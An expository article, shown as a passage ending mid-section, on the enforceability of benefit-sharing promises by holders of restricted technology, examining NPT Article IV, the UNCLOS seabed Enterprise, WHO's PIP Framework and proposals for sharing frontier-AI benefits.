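# Enforceability of benefit-sharing obligations on holders of restricted technology

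## What a benefit-sharing obligation is and when it can be enforced

A benefit-sharing obligation is a duty on those who hold a technology to give others a share of its products, income, know-how or use. It usually comes from a bargain in which some states accept limits on a dangerous or scarce technology, and the few states and companies that keep it promise them part of what it yields. The states that accept limits agree not to build the technology, to buy it only under inspection, or to hand over a material that its makers need. A technology is restricted when a treaty, an export control, a licence or someone's control of a scarce input limits its spread. The states and companies that have it are its holders, and the states that lack it are non-holders.

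The two sides of the bargain rarely perform at the same time. A non-holder gives up the option to develop weapons or hands over virus samples early, while the holder's share may come due decades later, under another government or during an emergency. What the non-holder can do then depends on whether the holder's duty is enforceable. A duty is enforceable when a named party can demand a defined performance and obtain a remedy if the holder refuses.

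### Three bargains, and a fourth under discussion

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), adopted in 1968, leaves nuclear weapons to the five states that had exploded one before 1967. Every other party renounces them and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under Article IV, all parties undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses (treaty text from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office). The supplier states that owe this exchange also license exports of nuclear equipment and can refuse a licence.

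In the 1970s, a handful of companies from industrial countries were learning to mine metal-bearing nodules on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. Under Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), a company may mine there only with a contract from an international authority and the sponsorship of a state party. Non-holders of the mining technology were to share in the yield through the Enterprise, an international mining company with a claim on sites that other applicants had to hand over. A 1994 agreement cut back much of what the Enterprise was to receive.

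Influenza vaccine makers need samples of new viruses, and non-holders of the technology have some of this scarce input. Public laboratories around the world collect the samples and pass them through a network that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework of 2011, a company that wants this material signs a contract called the SMTA2. These contracts are to give WHO real-time access to specific percentages of the vaccines, antivirals and diagnostics made in the next influenza pandemic, according to its *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework*.

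Similar promises have now been proposed for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports that frontier developers are mainly in the United States and China, and that export controls already restrict the spread of advanced chips. It attributes the calls for sharing to a wish for growth in poorer countries, a wish for technological self-determination, and the strategic aims of the leading states. The strategic motive is closest to the nuclear bargain, since a leading state would offer access to AI's benefits on condition that the recipient follows safety rules. Companies have also made promises. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle.

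Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as "efforts to support and accelerate international access" to what AI yields. Such efforts can be purely a matter of policy, which a government or company may drop at will. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) make the stronger moral claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including people who contributed nothing to making them. They do not specify which institutions this would require, and they concede that their argument from human rights raises the question of who bears the duty. A court would have to answer that question, because a claimant has to name a defendant.

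### What a holder can share

Dennis and colleagues sort AI benefits into development resources, access to systems, and financial proceeds. A finer division is more useful for enforcement, because benefits differ in how easily anyone can check that they were delivered and how easily the holder can take them back.

Money is the simplest benefit to check, because a claimant can see whether royalties from seabed mining or a share of an AI company's profits have reached the account. But payments do not spread the technology itself, and they are less useful when the goods they are meant to buy have sold out. This is why there is interest in sharing products such as vaccine doses, reactor fuel and refined metal. A claimant can count these, but when they are supplied matters as much as how many there are. A vaccine dose that leaves the factory during a pandemic is worth far more than a surplus dose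 a year later.

A holder may also keep the technology and let others use it, as with hosted access to an AI model. The model runs on the holder's computers, users send it requests, and the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) never leave. The holder has to keep providing this access and can cut it off in minutes. By contrast, nobody can take back know-how once engineers have absorbed it, which is why it is the benefit that holders of dangerous technology are most reluctant to share. The last kind of benefit is a share in control, through votes, board seats or equity, which gives non-holders a say in whether they receive the other benefits.

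Ordinary trade will deliver some of these benefits without any obligation. Dennis and colleagues list redundancy as the first objection to AI benefit sharing, because market forces may spread AI widely and quickly. An obligation matters when the holder would prefer not to sell, for example because of a shortage, a quarrel with the recipient, or an objection from its own export-control office.

### Six questions to put to any promise

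1. Who owes the duty, a state or a company? A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and much restricted technology belongs to companies. A contract can bind a company directly. The SMTA2 does so, as a legally binding contract between the WHO and the recipient of the virus material, according to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*.
2. How exactly does the text define what the holder must deliver? Quantity, quality, price and date are the usual gaps.
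3. What triggers the duty? It may be a calendar date, a request, the start of commercial production or the declaration of a pandemic. A holder that controls the trigger largely controls the duty.
4. Who may claim? A promise to "developing countries" or "humanity" names a beneficiary without saying which state or body can complain.
5. Before what forum can the claimant bring the case, and with what remedy? An arbitrator who can order delivery in a month is worth more to a claimant than a committee that can express concern.
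6. How can the holder get out? The exits include withdrawal, an emergency clause, renegotiation, and a plea that performance has become impossible.

A single defect can make a benefit-sharing promise unenforceable. Specifying an exact quantity is of little use if nobody has standing to demand it, and even a permanent court can do little to enforce a text that states only an aspiration.

### Duty of effort and duty of result

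Whether a benefit-sharing obligation can be enforced depends on whether it is a duty of result or a duty of effort, a common distinction in law. Suppose that a state, Norland, is the only maker of a certain reactor fuel and promises to deliver forty fuel assemblies to its neighbour Sudland's port by 30 June each year. Norland has a duty of result. If only thirty arrive, it has broken its promise, and Sudland can prove the breach with a delivery record. If Norland instead promises to make every reasonable effort to help Sudland obtain fuel, it has a duty of effort. Even if no assemblies arrive, that alone does not prove a breach. Sudland would have to show that Norland did less than a reasonable supplier would have done, and most of the evidence for that (production schedules, licensing files, other customers' orders) is in Norland.

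UNIDROIT's *Content, Third Party Rights and Conditions*, a chapter of model rules for international commercial contracts, sets out separate tests for a duty to achieve a result and a duty of best efforts. Failure to achieve a promised result is in itself non-performance, except in cases of force majeure (events beyond the party's control). A party that promises best efforts must do what a reasonable person of the same kind would do in the same circumstances, so a specialist firm must do more than an ordinary one. When the type of duty is unclear, judges should consider the contract's wording, its price and other terms, the normal risk of failure, and how far the other party can influence the outcome. For example, a merchant who promises twenty tons of steel on a set date must deliver it, but a space agency whose past launches failed 22% of the time only has to be properly diligent in trying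 to reach orbit. Similarly, a firm that trains another's engineers in a new chemical process cannot promise that they will master it. By this reasoning, a promise of know-how, or of anything from an immature technology, will tend to count as a duty of best efforts unless the contract clearly provides otherwise.

The distinction also matters when a state is responsible for its companies' conduct. A state that sponsors a seabed miner has a "responsibility to ensure" that the miner keeps the rules. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, interprets this as the state's duty to use adequate means and do its utmost. The state is liable for its own failure to do this, but not automatically for a breach by the company. The same reading would probably apply to a treaty in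 which states undertook to "ensure" that their companies share a benefit, so a state could meet its obligation even if its company shared nothing.

UNIDROIT's commentary treats a duty of result as more onerous than a duty of effort. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice called the distinction useful but not watertight, and said neither type is automatically more onerous. It gave examples from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Filing a national climate plan every five years is a procedural duty of result. Pursuing measures to carry out the plan is a duty of effort, for which the court set a stringent standard.

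The part of the opinion closest to benefit-sharing is about the Paris Agreement's requirement that developed countries "shall provide financial resources" to developing ones. The judges held that this duty is legally binding even though the agreement sets no amount, and that the level of finance can be assessed from several factors, including donors' capacity and recipients' needs. A developing country can therefore point to a binding duty, but it still cannot say how much any single donor owes it in a given year.

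### Why binding and enforceable differ

The standard vocabulary for this gap comes from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), which divides the legal character of an arrangement into three properties. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is the degree to which the rule unambiguously defines the conduct it calls for. Delegation is the degree to which the parties have authorized third parties, such as courts, to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. The paper's examples show that each property can be high or low regardless of the others.

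| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) | High | High | High |
| Original European competition rules | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security, 1975 | Low | High | Low |

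"Legally binding" describes only the first column, obligation. An enforceable duty needs an entry in all three columns. Of the six questions, who owes the duty and how the holder can get out of it belong under obligation, the definition and the trigger under precision, and the claimant and the forum under delegation.

A binding duty has some legal consequences even without a court to enforce it. As Abbott and colleagues explain, an injured state may complain through diplomatic channels, and the state in breach owes reparation, which means restoring what it took or withheld or, if that is impossible, paying money. These remedies are often hard to obtain, so international law also permits proportionate self-help, such as withdrawing an equivalent trade concession or suspending aid. Self-help favours states with something to withdraw, and a non-holder may have little that the holder would miss.

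A vague benefit-sharing obligation is also hard to enforce. Abbott and colleagues observe that many treaty provisions are too general for anyone to meaningfully assess compliance, and that where courts are weak or absent, the actors a vague norm is meant to govern mostly interpret it themselves. The holder of a technology would then judge whether it has shared enough. European competition rules were also vague, but judges and officials had the authority to interpret them, and over time produced a rich body of law. A loosely worded promise to share may therefore still be enforceable, provided someone other than the holder can set the amount.

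States often leave these features out, mostly on purpose. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) examined a random sample of agreements registered with the UN and found that about half have provisions for resolving disputes, but under a third of environmental agreements do. Formal treaty status, mandatory dispute resolution and monitoring make a promise more credible by worsening the consequences of breaking it. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman argues that rational states nevertheless sometimes prefer an agreement that is easier to violate. A holder has reason to prefer one because it expects to be the party that must carry out the obligation.

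Enforceability does not settle whether holders deliver, since a holder may keep an unenforceable promise for decades or break an enforceable one on the day it falls due. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could use it to study whether a more legal form leads to more compliance. They also point out that states follow rules for reasons unconnected with legal status, such as concern for reciprocity, their reputation or an institution they value.

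There are four main views of what makes holders honour a benefit-sharing obligation. One is that a general treaty promise, such as Article IV of the NPT, gives every party a lasting right that practical cooperation can build on. Another is that non-holders need specific duties and an international operator, such as the Enterprise, to receive and use what the holders hand over. A third is that contracts should bind companies to stated deliveries, as the WHO's contracts with vaccine makers do. The fourth, sceptical view is that holders deliver only as long as it serves their interests, whatever the legal form.

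## The case for a general treaty promise: Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Supporters of a general treaty promise usually base their case on the NPT. The states that gave up nuclear weapons accepted a precise ban and regular inspections. They received two paragraphs of broad language on peaceful uses, with no amounts, prices or dates. *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) defends this arrangement. Goodman, who worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years, thinks the record of cooperation is strong and that debates over the exact scope of the right tend to be "both bitter and pointless".

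### What each phrase obliges anyone to do

Under paragraph 1, nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Goodman explains that the NPT recognizes a right states already had as sovereigns, rather than granting a new one. Lawyers would call it a liberty, as opposed to a claim on somebody else. A state with this liberty may build a reactor, but nobody has to sell it the parts. Paragraph 1 therefore protects a non-holder against the charge that its inspected reactor violates the NPT, but does not oblige any holder to deliver anything.

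Parties must also comply with Articles I and II when exercising the right, which ban passing on nuclear weapons and acquiring them, and Article III requires inspections. Sokolski (2010), in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, argues for a narrower reading. In his view, inspectors cannot reliably detect a diversion from a fuel-making plant early enough to prevent a bomb, so such a plant may not count as peaceful. He acknowledges that most foreign ministries, including those of Iran and the United States, read the right more broadly.

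Paragraph 2 imposes a duty on all parties, who "undertake to facilitate" an exchange of equipment, materials and information. "Undertake" is binding, and the International Court of Justice read it as a formal promise in its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia. "Facilitate" is much weaker, since a state can make an exchange easier without supplying anything itself. Suppose Sudland wants to buy a research reactor, and Norland refuses the export licence because Sudland has a poor record with inspectors. Norland can answer that it has trained Sudland's physicists and given money to the IAEA, and Sudland would find it hard to prove a breach. Sudland would have a better case if Norland banned all nuclear dealings with it, including the supply of medical isotopes, over an unrelated fishing dispute.

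Article IV calls for the "fullest possible" exchange, and governments disagree about which of those two words matters more. Ford (2005), in *NPT Article IV*, a speech for the US government, read the phrase as acknowledging that states may limit their cooperation. He concluded that the NPT obliges no holder to share any specific technology, and that suppliers should withhold help they believe would promote proliferation. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing countries, treats "fullest" as the standard suppliers must meet. The treaty does not specify who judges what is possible, but in practice the exporting government decides each time it rules on a licence.

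Parties "in a position to do so" must also cooperate in contributing to peaceful applications, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas, but the treaty does not list which states these are. Shaker (1980), a member of Egypt's delegation to the negotiations, points out in the history *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* that the category is relative, since the same country may contribute to some states and benefit from others. A claimant would therefore struggle to show that any one state had contributed too little. Together, the phrases amount to a binding duty to make an effort.

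### What the drafters turned down

The vagueness of Article IV was deliberate. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the negotiating committee in Geneva and wrote the drafts together. Their first joint text, of August 1967, gave parties only a right to take part in the exchange of information. Other states then asked for more, and Shaker traces what happened to their proposals.

| Proposed by | Proposal | Result in the final treaty |
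|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Replace the "right to participate" in the exchange with an undertaking to facilitate it | Both phrases |
| Italy | Add a separate paragraph on the supply of nuclear material and equipment | The words "equipment" and "materials" |
| Italy | Commit nuclear-weapon states to transfer set amounts of nuclear material at a reduced price | Nothing |
| Mexico | Impose a "duty to contribute", according to ability | A duty to "co-operate in contributing" |
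| Switzerland | Turn the sharing of civilian by-products of weapons research into a legal commitment | A principle in the preamble |
| Chile | Give attention to countries less advanced in nuclear technology | "Due consideration" for the needs of developing areas |

Italy had the most practical worry, because it had little coal or oil and its reactors ran largely on enriched uranium, which came mainly from the United States. Its delegate argued that states without nuclear weapons had to be able to rely on supplies at all times. Italy's proposal won wide support, but the co-chairs responded by adding two words to the treaty and a sentence to the UN resolution commending it. The sentence states that signatories "will be able to acquire" nuclear material and equipment, but it doesn't name a supplier and the resolution is not binding.

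Mexico's proposed duty to contribute would have made the biggest legal difference. Canada objected that a "duty" might oblige holders to comply with every request, and Britain worried that countries would expect to receive for nothing what others had worked hard to produce. The United States also thought the wording too sweeping. Even Mexico's delegate described the duty as "imperfect and general" and expected its practical effect to depend on the will of the nuclear powers. He added that private patents on much of the knowledge legally limited what a state could contribute. The final wording is weaker still, because a state can "co-operate in contributing" without promising any particular contribution.

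The United States described Article IV differently to different audiences. When it presented the final wording at the UN in May 1968, its representative called the sharing clause "a commitment to action by nuclear Powers" and by others able to contribute. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled American nuclear exports, told the Senate that Article IV would not compel the country to start costly programmes or meet all requests. It also said the article would not override the Atomic Energy Act or stop the United States from deciding requests case by case. According to US negotiating records cited by Goodman, existing patent and export laws would stand, and no supplier would have to provide material or technology.

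Under the general law of treaties, drafting history can confirm a meaning or settle an ambiguity. The rejected amendments are good evidence of what the parties agreed to because every delegation knew of them. The assurance to one country's senators is weaker evidence because it was not addressed to the other parties. Both suggest that Article IV creates no duty to supply. States asked for such duties and still signed the treaty after the drafters declined to include them.

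Some tried again within months, at a conference of non-nuclear-weapon states in September 1968. Switzerland proposed effective access to secret technology, particularly for uranium enrichment. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and it can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. The conference's resolution only invited nuclear-weapon states to tell the IAEA regularly whether they could declassify such information.

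### What the holders have delivered

Goodman's main evidence is that the IAEA's annual spending on assistance grew from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024. Most of this sixty-fold rise reflects inflation and growth in world population and IAEA membership. He estimates that the increase is about 50% more than those three factors explain. This implies that the 1968 programme, scaled up for all three, would have cost roughly $104 million in 2024, and that only the other $52 million or so is real expansion. That is real growth of about 0.7% a year over 56 years. The programme has still outgrown the world economy by about 50%.

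The money pays for technical cooperation, meaning training, equipment and advice. It helps countries treat cancer with radiation, for example, and control disease-carrying insects by releasing sterilized males. *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (Vienna Group of Ten, 2024), a paper by eleven mostly European states, reports that 146 IAEA members have taken part in the programme, including 35 of the least developed countries. Divided evenly among the 146 members, the 2024 spending would be about $1 million each, which is useful for a hospital or a laboratory but a tiny fraction of the cost of a power reactor.

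The programme also relies on voluntary contributions. The IAEA pays for inspections mainly from its regular budget, to which every member must contribute an assessed share. Technical cooperation depends mainly on extra donations for particular projects and on a separate fund, for which members agree a yearly target but choose how much to give. The inspections that non-holders accepted therefore have more secure funding than the technical cooperation they received in return. Non-Aligned states regularly ask donors to keep up their payments but cannot require them to do so.

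It is hard to tell how much of this growth the NPT caused. The IAEA is older than the treaty, and Shaker notes that its rules on assistance do not discriminate between parties and non-parties. As evidence of an effect, Goodman cites the extra money that donors gave to projects in NPT countries to show that joining brought tangible benefits. After the first Review Conference in 1975, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada all promised preferential help to parties. At the 2010 conference, the United States and Japan helped launch the Peaceful Uses Initiative, a channel for additional donations to the IAEA. Holders have to defend their record at these conferences, held about every five years, and several have brought funding. This regular review, which works without a court, is probably the best argument for a general promise.

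The spread of nuclear power, from six countries in 1968 to over 30 today, is weaker evidence. As Goodman says, most nuclear cooperation takes place through agreements between governments and contracts between companies. Much of it might have happened without Article IV, since vendors wanted customers and governments wanted electricity. According to Shaker, India and Pakistan, with American and Canadian financing, were the only developing countries with working nuclear power plants up to 1972. Neither has ever joined the NPT. Statistical studies of nuclear aid also find that suppliers' strategic interests help explain who receives it.

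A general promise is better able than a specific one to survive a change in technology. Article V of the NPT, for example, promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use for digging canals and for mining. It was more specific than Article IV, and even included rules on what holders could charge for the explosives. Sokolski reports that no state ever applied for this help or offered it, because cleaning up the radioactive debris would have cost more than using ordinary explosives. Under Article IV, donors could move into cancer treatment and pest control without amending the treaty.

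### The critics' reading

The Non-Aligned Movement's main complaint is about what suppliers refuse to sell, which growth in aid does not address. Speaking for the group in August 2024, Indonesia called restrictions on peaceful nuclear exports to developing countries "inconsistent with the Treaty", according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2024). In the same statement, the group accepted that new supplies should require full inspections and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. But it objects to the further conditions that suppliers have set among themselves.

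China has taken this complaint to the UN General Assembly, which adopted Chinese-sponsored resolutions on international cooperation in peaceful uses in 2021, 2022 and 2024. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) reports that support grew over the three votes. The resolutions put political pressure on suppliers but do not legally oblige them to export anything. China also argues that governments increasingly use export controls as a geopolitical tool, but it belongs to the group of suppliers whose controls the developing states criticize.

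Iran makes the broader claim that sanctions on its nuclear programme and attacks on its nuclear facilities violate its rights under the NPT. Goodman replies that the UN Security Council imposed its sanctions under the UN Charter, which the NPT did not change, after the IAEA had found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. This reply does not apply to sanctions that individual states added on their own or to military attacks. Goodman notes that many countries, though not all, consider attacks on nuclear facilities a violation of the laws of war. Iran may therefore have a legal grievance about the attacks even if Article IV is the wrong basis for it.

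The legal scholar Daniel Joyner gave the critics a more general theory in *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2011). He argued that peaceful use, non-proliferation and disarmament are equal pillars of the treaty, and that the nuclear-weapon states had wrongly ranked non-proliferation first. Ford used this ranking in his speech, concluding that the treaty's non-proliferation goals "must be foremost". Paragraph 1 of Article IV favours the suppliers because it makes the right to peaceful use subject to Articles I and II, but paragraph 2, which contains the duty to facilitate, favours the critics because it has no such condition.

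If Joyner is right, a supplier that refuses an export owes the buyer a good reason related to proliferation, and refusing for commercial advantage would breach the treaty. On Ford's reading, the supplier's own judgment largely determines whether a refusal is justified. Even if the treaty's pillars ranked equally, a developing state could not say which reactor it was owed, from which country or at what price, because the treaty does not specify those terms.

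### Enrichment, reprocessing and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The disagreement is greatest over enrichment and reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Either can produce material for a bomb. Goodman argues that the NPT generally permits a party to do both under inspection, but gives it no right to receive the technology from anyone else.

Most of the restrictions come from outside the treaty. Article III of the treaty itself bars parties from exporting nuclear material and specialized equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states unless inspections apply. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, seven supplier governments went further and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Maletta and colleagues describe it as an informal arrangement, now of 48 states, whose guidelines are not legally binding. Each government applies the guidelines through its own export law,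 so a refusal to export is a national licensing decision.

The group tightened its rules on enrichment and reprocessing in 2011. Under the revised guidelines, a supplier should not authorize a transfer unless the recipient is an NPT party in full compliance, has no serious inspection breach under consideration at the IAEA, and applies export controls. The recipient should also have accepted the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, or a regional inspection system as an interim substitute. The regional option suits Brazil and Argentina, which inspect each other's facilities. Even a state that qualifies should as far as possible receive enrichment equipment as a sealed "black box", which it can operate but cannot easily copy, so that the supplier keeps the know-how.

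Developing states call this arrangement a cartel. The NPT does not require the additional protocol, and Brazil has argued that states without nuclear weapons should not take on more inspections while the nuclear powers do so little to disarm. In 1980, Shaker considered the aim of the group's early guidelines legitimate but objected that suppliers had negotiated them in secret and without developing countries, contrary to the cooperation that Article IV calls for. The group damaged its own case in 2008 by exempting India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, from its usual requirement of full inspections. Pakistan has long complained of special treatment for India, and NPT parties can reasonably ask what they gained by forgoing nuclear weapons.

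The suppliers reply that controls make trade possible. As Maletta and colleagues summarize the argument, common rules let buyers and sellers know in advance what conditions apply, and inspections reassure a seller that its goods will not end up in a weapon. This is persuasive for reactors, fuel and isotopes. The United States, for example, has 25 nuclear cooperation agreements covering 49 countries, all with non-proliferation conditions, and it would probably sell much less without them. But the argument does not apply to enrichment and reprocessing, where the controls are meant to keep the technology from spreading. Ford acknowledged this and defended the restrictions as consistent with Article IV. France has taken a middle position, that the right of access covers only non-sensitive items but that some rules on those items may be unduly strict.

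Goodman adds that there is little empirical evidence that export controls have infringed developing countries' rights. This may be true, but an outsider would have trouble collecting such evidence. Members of the group tell one another about refused exports in confidence, and nobody records the requests that buyers never made because they expected a refusal.

Suppliers have also tried to persuade states to give up the option of making their own fuel. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that states without full-scale enrichment or reprocessing plants should forgo them in exchange for reliable access to reactor fuel at reasonable cost. Ford told the 2005 conference that more than 170 parties had already decided they did not need such plants. Yet Sokolski lists Australia, Canada, South Africa, Jordan, Iran and Argentina among the states that would not give up their right to make fuel.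 Several of them had no plant at the time, so they were protecting the option to build one. A promise of fuel was a poor substitute for that option, since suppliers had cut off deliveries before. The IAEA has since tried to reduce this risk with a fuel bank.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties met again in New York in April and May 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports that most states welcomed the first draft's paragraphs on wider access to peaceful uses. The last draft was much shorter but kept a section on the subject. It would have reaffirmed peaceful use under effective safeguards as one of the treaty's core commitments, according to the association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus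 Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the last draft also kept general language on attacks or threats against peaceful nuclear facilities. It dropped earlier passages on the attacks on Iran's facilities and a reference to safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine.

The conference failed over other matters. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, then decided not to put the text forward. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, also describes wide disappointment with how much disarmament content the draft had lost.

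Peaceful uses were thus among the less contested subjects, but the section on them failed along with the rest of the document. The United States asked the conference to adopt some paragraphs, on reforming the review process, as a separate decision. China objected to adopting only part of a package, Russia also opposed the proposal, and it failed. A claim to benefits that depends on this forum can therefore fail because of disputes unrelated to benefits.

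The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out afterwards that the parties' legal obligations remain. Elbahtimy responds to this kind of reassurance by arguing that treaties draw their strength from political authority and continued investment by their members, and that three consecutive failed conferences have weakened both. His argument applies especially to Article IV, because political pressure is the main thing that gets states to provide money and equipment under its general wording. Some evidence suggests this pressure can survive a failed conference. In 2022, when Russia blocked the final document, a group of states still launched a dialogue to connect nuclear technology with development funding, although it created no new fund. The next Review Conference is due in 2031.

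### The six questions answered for Article IV

1. *Who owes the duty?* States do. All parties must facilitate the exchange, and those in a position to do so must also cooperate in contributing. Companies that own reactor designs or make fuel owe nothing under the treaty.
2. *What must they deliver?* The text has no quantity, quality, price or date. It covers equipment, materials and information in general, and the drafters rejected wording that would have created a firmer duty to supply.
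3. *What triggers the duty?* It applies at all times, so no event has to occur first. For any particular item, though, nothing moves until the supplier's government grants a licence or a donor decides to pay.
4. *Who may claim?* Every party has the right to participate in the exchange, which is better than a promise to "humanity". But a claimant would still have to show that one particular state, out of the many that share the duty, had failed it.
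5. *Before what forum, and with what remedy?* The NPT has no court of its own. Complaints go to a Review Conference that works by consensus, where a supplier can block any finding against itself, and the IAEA cannot order a state to export.
6. *How can a holder get out?* Any party may leave the NPT on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. A supplier hardly needs this exit, because it can refuse a licence or cut its voluntary contribution and remain a member in good standing.

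## The case for specific duties and an international operator: the seabed Enterprise

In the 1970s, developing states wanted a firmer promise on seabed mining than Article IV had given them on nuclear energy. Stoll (1995), in *The Transfer of Technology under the Implementation Agreement*, explains that governments had always taken "technical cooperation" to mean the help donors chose to give, and that "technology transfer" came into use when developing states began to claim more. These states regarded technology as an economic resource and wanted international rules on who could have it. This was part of their programme for a New International Economic Order, which sought to limit the exclusive rights of technology owners.

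Nodules on the deep ocean floor contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the "common heritage of mankind", and negotiators expected mining there to start soon and be profitable. Industrial states first proposed an international body to license companies, first come, first served. It could have taxed the companies and divided the revenue among all states. But developing states also wanted to mine, partly because they hoped the skills would be useful in other industries. They doubted that they could buy the equipment because, as Stoll recounts their argument, the mining companies would probably control the technology and try to keep it from newcomers.

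A general duty to promote technology transfer would not have solved this problem, since each company could still have refused to sell. Most developing states also lacked the money and engineers to open a mine. They therefore asked for specific duties in every mining contract and for a commonly owned company that could use what the contractors handed over. At first they wanted an international body to do all the mining, with help from commercial partners, but the industrial states would not accept a monopoly. In 1976 the US Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, offered to help finance the international company and to agree to some transfer of technology if private companies were guaranteed access to the seabed. The 1982 text built on that bargain.

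### How the 1982 design worked

Under Part XI of UNCLOS, no state or company may own any part of the international seabed. All rights in its minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. The Authority is based in Jamaica, and every party to UNCLOS is a member. It must provide for the "equitable sharing" of the financial and other economic benefits of mining. The article on sharing has no formula, but the rest of the design was more exact. The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) prints the 1982 clauses beside the ones that later replaced them.

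The first duty concerned mine sites. Under the parallel system, companies would mine some of the seabed while the Enterprise and developing states mined the rest. A company that wanted a contract had to find an area large and rich enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value, and give the Authority its survey data on both. The Authority then had 45 days to choose one part as the reserved area. A company that put the best nodules in one part risked losing that part, so it had a reason to divide the area fairly. The Enterprise had first claim on each reserved area. If it decided not to mine there, a developing state could apply, as could a company that such a state sponsored and effectively controlled.

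Article 5 of Annex III dealt with technology. Every mining contract had to include a promise to license the contractor's technology to the Enterprise on "fair and reasonable commercial terms and conditions". Technology meant specialized equipment and know-how, including manuals, designs and training, and the legal right to use them. The promise worked in four steps:

1. The Enterprise looked for the same or equally good technology on the open market.
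2. If it could not get any on fair commercial terms, the Authority could call on the contractor to supply its own.
3. If the two sides disagreed about whether the contractor's offer was fair, either could go to binding commercial arbitration. A contractor that lost had 45 days to improve its offer.
4. A contractor that still refused faced a fine, or the suspension or loss of its mining contract.

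The drafters also covered equipment that a contractor used but did not own. If that equipment was not generally on sale, the contractor could use it only after getting the owner's written assurance that the Enterprise could have it too.

Contracts had to include these promises until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production, so delays to its first mine would not have released contractors from them. Developing states could claim the same help, but they could use the technology only in the reserved part of the contractor's original area and could not pass it to a third state. They lost the claim if the Enterprise had already asked the same contractor for technology.

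Governments also had a fallback duty if the Enterprise still could not get suitable technology. The Authority could then convene the states with access to it, and each had to take "all feasible measures" within its own legal system to make it available. Stoll thinks these measures could in theory have included compulsory licences or even expropriation.

UNCLOS required the states parties to finance the Enterprise's first mine by lending it half the cost without interest and guaranteeing its borrowing for the other half, each in proportion to its share of the UN budget. If the mine cost $1 billion and Norland paid 10% of the UN budget, Norland would lend $50 million and guarantee another $50 million of debt. It would have to deposit promissory notes for its loan within 60 days of UNCLOS entering into force, or within 30 days of joining if it joined later. A preparatory commission was to work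 out the total cost, but a fixed scale determined each state's share, so the duty to finance the mine was a duty of result.

### The industrial states' objections

In July 1982 President Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would not sign UNCLOS because of its mining provisions. Stoll notes that one of Reagan's six reasons was the "stipulations relating to mandatory transfer of private technology". Reagan also objected that the rules would deter mining, gave the United States too little say in decisions, allowed amendments to bind it without its approval, did not assure future miners of access, and might let national liberation movements share in the proceeds.

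Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Italy and the Soviet Union would not join on these terms either, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Secretary-General's Informal Consultations on Outstanding Issues* (2002), a collection of negotiating documents. The Western governments wanted access for their companies on the basis of free enterprise. They thought a company that had paid for research should decide whether to sell the results. Part XI would have made it equip the Enterprise, a competitor with interest-free loans, sites surveyed at its rivals' expense, and up to ten years' exemption from payments to the Authority. The technology might also have spread further. Developing states could not pass it on to third states, but Stoll points out that the text did not prohibit the Enterprise from doing so.

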